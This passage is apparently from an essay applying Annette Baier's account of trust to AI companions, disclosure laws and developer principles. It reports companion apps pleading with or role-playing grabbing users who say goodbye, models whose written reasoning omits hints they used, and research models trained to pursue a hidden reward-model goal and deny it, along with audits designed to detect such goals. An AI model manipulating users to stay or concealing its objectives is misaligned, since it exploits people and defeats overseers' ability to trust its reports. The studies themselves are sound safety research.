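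Other apps mix subscriptions with advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular companion apps. Three carried ads and five sold premium features. Ads earn more the longer people chat, and subscriptions earn money until people cancel.

Many people come to these apps because they are lonely and stay because they become attached. Replika's typical users include people with few friends offline, bullied teenagers and people going through hard times, such as a death in the family. In a survey of 101 Replika users, De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. Lifetime subscribers felt closer to their companion than monthly or annual subscribers did.

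Companions can also make people feel needed. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions kept expressing needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions are unusual among the things people become attached to, because users both seek comfort from them and look after them.

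A café also profits from lonely regulars without anyone thinking it rotten, but a regular who makes friends may bring them to the café, whereas a Replika user who makes friends may well stop paying. Like Baier's shopkeeper, a companion company can wish its customers well until doing so costs it money, which may happen whenever one of them stops being lonely.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest. A company that wants people to stay can use these farewells to tell when they are about to leave.

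To test how the apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, and two of them classified the replies. They judged 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz emotionally manipulative, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app from a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

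The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies planned the messages, and the researchers leave open whether they come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. Users also write many of the characters on Character.ai, so a boyfriend character there may be possessive because a user described him that way. But Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without such messages, and a company that reads these results and changes nothing is knowingly relying on them.

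The researchers then tested such messages on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell as instructed, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a second experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these replies, with the neutral one worded differently, as if it came from an imaginary app. They then rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

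| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time the user stayed | Average messages the user sent | Other people's wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
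| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, and the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say worked best. The paper reports that such messages raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly ever answered, but the hint kept people for less than a minute and a half extra. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect does not seem to depend on attachment.

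People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the user said again that they were leaving. Of the users whose arm Jessie had grabbed, 43.5% answered politely, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

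### How close this comes to testing Baier's wording

The second version of Baier's test is whether a quality that someone relies on weakens once people know about the reliance. Most evidence about AI assistants bears on this only indirectly. The farewell messages are more useful because each plays on a recognisable quality, such as pity, politeness or curiosity. The first experiment measured how well that quality kept people in the conversation, and the second measured what people thought of the message when they could look at it from outside.

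Pity and politeness kept people from leaving for a while, but messages that exploited those reactions offended readers. Pleading and grabbing raised people's wish to stop using the app from 46 to 70 or more and made them more likely to warn others about it. In general, the more manipulative people found a message, the more they wanted to leave. This is roughly how Baier expected a person of normal pride to react.

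The hint that appealed to curiosity kept people longest in the first experiment and put nobody off in the second. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that messages like this go largely undetected, which makes them tempting for companies. But readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so some of them probably noticed the trick and did not mind it. People often say "one more thing" to each other when parting. Relying on people's curiosity may be like relying on their good nature or inattention, which Baier thought only sometimes survives exposure.

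The two experiments don't test Baier's idea directly because they used different people, so the researchers never observed the same person's pity or curiosity before and after that person learned of the tactic. People also find it easier to condemn an imaginary app than a companion they have talked to every night for a year. The researchers did not tell readers that the company profits when people stay.

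A better trial would use regular users of a companion app. The company would truthfully tell half of them that it uses these messages because they keep people chatting, and researchers would compare how long each half stayed after saying goodbye. The researchers could also measure attachment without asking users about it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this by telling participants that the servers were about to shut down and letting them either say goodbye to their AI or end the study at once.

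Some users have worked out the commercial motive for themselves. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika users' complaints, describes people who saw the chatbot's affection as a hypocritical lure to the premium plan and stopped valuing it once they saw its purpose. But people who complain are not typical of users, and many others stayed attached despite much worse news.

### When companions changed

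On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide, which subscribers had been paying for. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from before and after the change. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Users described heartbreak and rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka offered to let people who had joined before February bring back their old companions.

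These users already knew that Replika was software, and they now learned that a company could change their companion's character overnight without asking them. Their talk of refunds suggests that many trusted Luka less, but they grieved for the companion because they were still attached to it. Although the posts overrepresent people who were upset enough to write, they show that attachment to a companion can outlast trust in the company that provides it.

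Something similar happened with GPT-4o, although OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o from the service. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during GPT-5's launch demonstration. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days.

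Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of these posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said that people had built their work around it. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another told Altman that withdrawing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were.

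OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), which was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

GPT-4o's users could have known a good deal about the model by the time OpenAI withdrew it. The company had published two accounts of how an update made the model flatter people, and had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Users' attachment survived these statements, at least among people who read them. However, OpenAI had told users that they relied too much on the model, not that the company relied on their attachment. Withdrawing the model was some evidence that it didn't, although it brought GPT-4o back when paying customers objected.

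More specific knowledge may be harder to bear. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update. People who imagined no change scored 14 out of 100 for mourning the old companion, and those whose companion became better at language scored 21. Those who imagined that it could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once, and was deeply in love with over 600 of them, scored 40. Popular companion apps already do something like this, since the same software may declare its love in thousands of conversations at once. A user can know this in a general way and never think about it. But the experiment presented it as a change, so the results do not show how people would react to learning that it had always been true.

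### Reminding people that the companion is not human

Some laws require companion chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may be useless or harmful. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo says that people are more likely to confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Confiding then makes them more attached. A reminder may also hurt people who take comfort from a companion chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Their article is an opinion piece (WUWM, 2026) and does not report a trial of reminders.

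If they are right, reminding users that the companion is software does not apply Baier's test. The company would be relying partly on users knowing this, not on their forgetting it, and repeating a fact that users already know and like exposes nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people that a chatbot is an AI changes how they respond to it. It made no detectable difference in experiments on flattery and persuasion, but PsyPost reports a study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that researchers had introduced as human. Researchers who studied chatbot addiction think reminders could help, according to Neuroscience News. But among users who had formed an emotional attachment, building relationships with people reduced dependence most.

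A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A reminder that she was talking to an AI would only repeat what already made her sad.

### An informed choice, or a person who no longer minds

One can read this evidence as showing that many users have made an informed choice. People cry at films although they know the actors are acting. An attachment of this kind does not rest on a false belief that could be corrected. A widower who knows that Replika is software, knows what it costs and still looks forward to talking to it every evening does not need anyone's approval. He may also be better off, since De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that companions can relieve loneliness. Baier thought love normally survives the discovery that someone relies on it.

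Baier was thinking of a husband and wife, though, where the person who relies on the love also receives it. The widower loves the companion, and Luka relies on that love. This is more like the man who counted on his sister's love for their mother. The love lasted, but the sister was furious with him, and she could move their mother into her own house. The user who named his assistant Rui could not take GPT-4o elsewhere, a situation Lai calls "platform-bound companionship". If a user's attachment survives learning what the company relies on, that is evidence of the user's feelings for the companion, but it doesn't settle whether the company treats the user decently.

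On the other reading, users stay because they no longer resent being used, and Baier's test depends on that resentment. Companions may help to weaken it. According to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people often blame AIs less than humans for comparable wrongs. A woman whose companion begs her to stay may forgive him as she would forgive an insecure boyfriend, and never think about the company that benefits. She may also have decided that if she got angry, she would lose the only companionship she has.

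The sadness that some users report doesn't quite fit either reading. People can know what a companion app is, be unhappy about needing it, and keep using it. They are not contented victims, but their continued use is poor evidence that they are satisfied with the choice.

Nobody seems to have told a large group of users plainly that a company counts on their loneliness or their guilt at leaving. If someone did and the users stayed, researchers would still need more evidence to distinguish between the two readings.

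The ability to leave is probably the best evidence. Users lack it when the companion pleads at every goodbye, when they are lonely and have nobody else, or when the companion cannot exist outside one company's service. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users to imagine an update that either made their companion cold or changed nothing. Among those who imagined a cold companion, people who could return to the old version mourned less than those who could not (39 against 51 out of 100), but still more than people whose companion had not changed. Companies could go further and let users take a companion's memories and character to a rival service. If most users still stayed, that would be much stronger evidence than their staying is now.

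Effects on wellbeing also matter, but they are hard to measure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, in which heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a companion to some of the people who want one and ask the rest to wait a few months. If the first group became less lonely and saw their friends as much as before, the company would be profiting from something good for them. If their friendships faded, their fondness for the companion would be little evidence that it was good for them.

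Researchers could also ask people later what they think of the relationship, including those who have stopped using the app and those who have since made friends. Their answers would be more reliable than a company's prediction that they will be grateful, but would still have biases. Former users may be embarrassed, and someone who spent $299.99 on a lifetime subscription has a reason to think it was worth it.

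These signs may conflict. A woman may be free to leave, grow lonelier and still say five years later that she was glad of the companion. It then seems right to give most weight to her own judgement, as long as she had other people to turn to when she made it. If she could not leave, her approval counts for less, since she may have talked herself into accepting what she could not change.

The pleading farewells are easier to judge. A user who says goodbye has already chosen to leave, and a companion that role-plays grabbing her arm or tells her it needs her is working against that choice. This is wrong if she uses the app freely, and worse if she has stopped minding how it treats her.

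## What laws and companies disclose, and what disclosure does to trust

The European Union, California and New York all require some AI companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. That disclosure is most of what lawmakers have asked for so far. It does not tell a user why the maker of her AI companion wants her to keep talking to it, and none of the three laws requires a company to tell users what it relies on in them.

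### What companies must tell users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets disclosure rules for AI systems. In the current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must design systems that interact with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well-informed and observant. Providers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Businesses that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, and businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Any company that offers an AI system under its own name counts as a provider, so an operator with its own branded chatbot will often be one.

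These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the chatbot notice. The Council of the European Union (2026) gave companies with systems already on the market four more months to mark generated content. That period ended on 2 December 2026, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, so all of Article 50 now applies. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

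The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the chatbot notice must contain. Companies must tell people about the "artificial, non-human nature" of the chatbot. Stating this only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually do. The Commission expects reminders where people may become attached to the chatbot, as with companion apps, or where a mistake could seriously harm them, as with health or financial advice. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

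The Commission says the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust accordingly. The notice can help someone who would otherwise think she was writing to a nurse. It does little for the woman who asks ChatGPT about a lump in her neck, since she already knows ChatGPT is an AI. To adjust her trust further, she would need to know how often it is wrong about lumps and whether anyone gains from what it tells her.

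The part of Article 50 that comes closest to the question of interests covers AI agents, which book tables or negotiate contracts for people. According to the European Commission, an agent must tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A restaurant that takes a call from an agent will therefore learn which customer the agent is calling for, but the rule does not require anyone to tell the customer whether the restaurant's booking service pays the agent's maker.

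The emotion rule is also narrower than it sounds, because the act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If a companion app infers from a user's voice that she is lonely, the company running it may have to tell her. The rule doesn't apply if the app infers this from what she types, although the company can use the knowledge just as much.

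New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares what the three laws, as enacted, require companies to tell users.

| Law | What users must learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | That they are interacting with an AI | By the first interaction, with reminders in riskier settings |
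| California, SB 243 | That the companion is not human, and that companions may not suit some minors | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled; at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| New York, companion law | That they are not communicating with a human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours in a long conversation |

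Both American laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, which may matter more than the notices. Neither law requires a company to tell users that it earns more the longer they stay.

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required companies to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, or otherwise encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this provision before passing the bill. It would have banned these practices rather than required companies to disclose them, but it dealt with a quality of the user that a company can exploit.

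New York has gone further on pricing. Since 2025, a shop that uses a customer's personal data to set her price automatically has had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". She can infer from this that the shop may be counting on her to pay more than the next customer, though the notice does not state it. The notice is much closer to the disclosure Baier's test calls for than a banner reminding her that she is on a website would be.

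In Europe, general consumer law covers incentives more fully than the AI Act does. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids misleading omissions, including hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when that could affect what people buy. A shop would probably break it if its AI assistant presented paid recommendations as impartial advice. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors they use to rank what users see, but the European Commission notes that this rule covers recommender systems, which in principle do not talk to users directly. So people can find out roughly why a social network showed them a post, but Article 50 of the AI Act gives them no matching right to learn why a chatbot praised their business plan.

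The AI Act also bans companies from using AI to exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that seriously distort the person's behaviour. This resembles Baier's objection to relying on fear or gullibility, but the ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Flattering a man about his restaurant every day would rarely meet that standard. A company that breaks the ban does not have to tell the people it exploited.

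Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation on how they trained and tested a model and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets a summary of the training content. A novelist might learn from it whether her books were used, but not whether the company has since tuned the model to keep her subscribed.

### The principles developers publish

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these come closer to Baier's test than the laws do. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also tells Claude to have no hidden agenda and not to lie about itself or its reasoning, although Claude may decline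 to explain them.

This is a kind of expressibility test, since it checks whether a form of influence could be disclosed. But it depends on whether the influencer would be comfortable disclosing it, while Baier's test depends on how disclosure would affect the person being influenced. A model that regarded flattery as kindness might be comfortable saying, "I praise your poems because it cheers you up," but the poet might be mortified to hear it. The two tests agree only if the model is good at judging how the poet would react.

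In the constitution, Anthropic also writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good and not because they feel compelled. Much like Baier's test, this concerns which of a user's qualities a relationship should depend on. Anthropic adds that it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake.

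OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. In the late 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by hiding relevant facts or stressing some viewpoints and leaving out others. It also tells them not to treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. These rules cover the content of answers more directly than Anthropic's question about comfort. An assistant that plays down a rival's product to help OpenAI breaks them even if it would be happy to admit doing so.

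An agenda "of its own" does not include other people's agendas, however. If a bank instructs an assistant to recommend the bank's savings account, the agenda is the bank's. OpenAI and Anthropic limit what operators can ask for, and Anthropic says that operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. A user has to trust that the model will detect when an instruction crosses that line.

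The larger difference is that these documents govern the model, not the company. Suppose an assistant follows its principles perfectly. It never flatters, it is open about its reasons, and it tells a lonely user to ring his brother. The company, however, trains on his chats by default, makes cancelling take three phone calls and sends him a notification whenever he has been away for a week. The assistant has no hidden agenda, but the company is relying on the man's inertia. The relationship can therefore fail Baier's test even when both companies' principles are satisfied.

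Both companies make some commitments of their own. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and promises to be open about significant further changes to that behaviour in ChatGPT. Anthropic's promises in the constitution are mostly to Claude. For example, it promises to explain its reasoning and to preserve the weights of the models it has released. American consumer law gives users one way to hold a company to what it publishes, because a false statement to customers can count as deception. But a court would struggle to decide whether a model had been "comfortable".

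In her Tanner Lectures, Baier said, "Healthy trust rarely needs to declare itself", and she regarded "Trust me!" as a danger signal. It would be unfair to apply that warning to a document that describes to strangers how a new kind of product should behave, since they have nothing else to go on. But the same lectures contain a better reason for caution about written principles. Baier argued that being trustworthy takes more than behaving dependably, or a "well-programmed robot" would qualify. It takes judgement about what is good for the other person, and people who trust someone are willing to wait to see how that judgement turns out. Anthropic says that it, too, prefers cultivating judgement to laying down rules. If so, reading Claude's constitution can't settle whether users should trust Claude, and at some point someone has to look at how things went for those users.

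### Who could make a truthful disclosure

A user who wants to know why her assistant keeps agreeing with her may ask it. The answer will sound informed, but the assistant does not remember being trained the way she remembers school. It learns about itself mostly from text written before its training finished, examples its makers added, and any standing instructions.

Models can incorrectly describe even what they have just done. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model internally added 36 and 59. It estimated the size of the answer by one route, found the last digit by another, and combined the two. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, probably repeating how people explain sums.

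Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model had evidently used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. A user reading an explanation that left out the hint would have thought that the model had worked out the answer by itself. Newer models may do better, but a user cannot tell from the explanation alone.

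Models can accurately report some of their own tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained a model on examples in which someone repeatedly chose the riskier of two gambles. None of the examples described this as risk-taking, but when asked about itself, the model called itself bold and risk-seeking. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession after each answer, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. In tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, the model both broke the rules and failed to confess in about 4% of cases on average.

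This work may eventually let an assistant warn a user that it has just flattered her. But it still couldn't tell her why the company allows the flattery, which is the disclosure that Baier's test needs. Suppose a manager saw that flattered users came back more often and decided to leave the flattery in. The model might be able to report that it flatters people, but it couldn't report the manager's reason, because that is in meeting notes the model has no access to.

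Outside auditors could check a model without relying on what it says about itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret goal, which was to do whatever it believed would get a high score from a reward model, the software that rates answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models give high scores to odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. It then added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also added features that it had read about but had never been trained to include, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit the goal when asked.

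Four teams who did not know the model's goal then investigated it, and three found the goal. They searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing its goal, and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into parts that people can label. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the goal.

A model with the goal of pleasing its scorer is a reasonable stand-in for a sycophantic assistant, so the result is encouraging. But the teams that succeeded knew there was something to find, and they could inspect the model's inner workings and training data, which companies rarely show outsiders. The researchers had also planted a single goal, whereas a commercial model's habits come from many scores mixed together.

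*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, gives auditors 56 models to practise on. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The researchers found that tools that worked well on their own did not always help an AI investigator that had to decide how to use them.

Even a perfect audit of a model would show only what the model tends to do. To apply Baier's test, an auditor would also need to see the company's records, including those of its experiments on users, to find out what the company knew and why it left things as they were. Financial auditors already examine a company's accounts.

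The EU's AI Office can request information from companies, inspect their premises and fine them, according to the Council of the European Union. When an assistant is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Digital Services Act also requires its maker to assess the risks and pay for an audit. But the AI Office has to keep trade secrets confidential. It could learn that a company relies on its customers' inattention, which is usually legal, and the customers might hear of it only if the company had broken a law.

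The company knows its reasons best and has the most to lose by stating them. The model can reach every user but lacks this information, and a regulator may have it but be unable to share it. A truthful disclosure would probably have to come from the company and be checked by an outsider with access to its records. The historians who remind American presidents of posterity do a similar job in Baier's account of well-designed roles.

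### What happened when people came clean

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, while advisers could look more closely and then gave the estimators a suggestion. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was more accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the higher the estimator guessed, and in one of these the estimators knew it.

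Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they had no conflict of interest, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. They guessed higher and earned less money than estimators who had not been warned. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and because they felt entitled to exaggerate once estimators had been warned and could look after themselves.

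An AI model has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but something similar could happen at the company. Suppose it adds a notice that its assistant earns commission on hotels. Users become a little more sceptical and bookings fall. If the company keeps tuning the assistant to increase bookings, the assistant will become more persuasive until bookings recover, even if nobody intends this. Staff who object may be told that the company has already informed users about the commission.

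People also find it awkward to act on what they learn. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between two dice lotteries, one clearly better than the other. An adviser who would gain if they chose the worse one recommended it. People who were told of the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have felt like calling the adviser corrupt or taking away the adviser's reward. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the interest, or when people could decide in private.

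This result is a problem for anyone who measures trust by asking people about it, since trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions. It may matter less for a chatbot, which few people would worry about insulting, but it could matter more for a companion that has just told a user how much it needs her. It's also another reason to have someone other than the assistant make the disclosure.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and could then truthfully report that they had none. Requiring companies to publish what they rely on in their users might likewise help mainly by changing what companies do before anyone reads the notice. For example, a product manager who has to write "We rely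 on subscribers forgetting to cancel" may decide to send them a reminder instead.

Being honest can also make people lose trust they deserve. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people learned that someone had used AI in their work. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if it had used AI in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Softening the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it.

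### Why lost trust is not a failed test

The 16% fall in students' trust does not show that the professor had been relying on their ignorance. He may have assumed that everyone knew. Some students may dislike AI, and others may think it grades badly, which is a doubt about competence. The relationship would fail Baier's test if he had known they would object and had counted on their not finding out.

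Everett and colleagues distinguish between whether a system deserves trust, whether people think it does, and whether they act on its advice. Researchers tend to conflate these, but people have acted on advice from AI moral advisers they distrusted. Questionnaires often combine questions about whether a system is reliable and whether one would depend on it into a single trust score. Everett and colleagues also describe a distinction between trusting a system to perform well and trusting it to be ethical and sincere. Only the second kind of trust bears on Baier's test, but a drop in the overall score could come from a loss of either.

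The EU intends these notices to help people adjust their trust, so a drop in trust is good if people trusted a chatbot too much before. A company might complain that this punishes it for being open, a problem that Gulati and Oliver foresaw. The company could be right in the short term, but users would still be better informed.

Trust that stays steady after a disclosure is also poor evidence that it passes Baier's test, because users may have missed the notice or not believed it. In the experiments on flattery and on advertising, warnings changed people's behaviour very little, and it is doubtful how much people had taken in. An experiment on Baier's test therefore has to observe the relied-on quality directly and check separately what people understood.

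### An experiment on inattention

Suppose a company's assistant lists sources beneath its answers, and about one in ten of those sources does not support the answer. The company has noticed that few users ever open any, so it has put off repairing the sources, relying on its users' inattention.

Researchers could recruit regular users of the assistant and watch for two weeks how often each of them opens a source before acting on an answer. This gives a measure of inattention for each person before they know anything. The researchers would then divide the users at random into four groups:

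- The first group gets no message.
- The second learns something unwelcome that has nothing to do with sources, such as a price rise.
- The third learns that about one source in ten does not support the answer.
- The fourth learns the same, and also that the company put off repairing the sources because so few people open them.

The last two groups know equally well that the sources are unreliable, so any difference between them comes from learning that somebody was counting on them not to look. Baier's test is about this knowledge. The second group shows how much people's behaviour changes just because the company has annoyed them.

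Suppose, using invented figures, that in the month after the messages, 10% of people in the first two groups open a source before acting on an important answer, compared with 20% in the third group and 26% in the fourth. Of the fourth group's 16-point increase over the first two, ten points would come from learning about the errors and six from learning about the reliance. To reliably detect the difference between 20% and 26% by the usual standards, researchers would need about 770 people in each group. For a difference of three points, they would need about 2,900. A company with millions of users could run either study, but a university department would find it expensive.

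The researchers should also ask people separately how much they trust the assistant's accuracy and the company's good faith. The third and fourth groups' messages should lower trust in the assistant's accuracy by about the same amount. Only the fourth group's message should much affect trust in the company's good faith. Combining the two answers with what people do gives four possible results for the fourth group, compared with the third.

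| | More people check the sources | No more people check than before |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the company's good faith falls** | The company's reliance fails the test: people resent it and act on it | People resent the reliance but don't act on it, perhaps out of habit or resignation |
| **Trust in its good faith holds** | People forgive the company but no longer let it rely on them | They may accept the reliance, or may not have taken it in |

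The result at the bottom right is the hardest to interpret. To do so, the researchers would first ask people what the message had said, and exclude those who could not remember it or did not believe it. They would then ask the rest whether they were all right with the arrangement. A user who says she only uses the assistant to settle arguments about football and doesn't care about its sources has accepted the reliance, but one who says "I suppose that's how they all are" probably hasn't.

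It would also help to let people leave without losing their saved conversations, and to measure again after three months how much they check. People often respond to a warning for a week or two and then slip back, so reliance on their inattention might survive being exposed simply because paying attention is tiring.

The message to the fourth group has to be true, or the study would itself rely on the participants' ignorance. The study is therefore limited to companies that have made such a decision and are willing to tell thousands of customers about it. A regulator with access to a company's internal experiments would be better placed, because it could pick a practice that the company already knows about from its own records and require the company to send the message to a random sample of users. The company would also learn from the study whether honesty hurt its business as much as it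 had feared.
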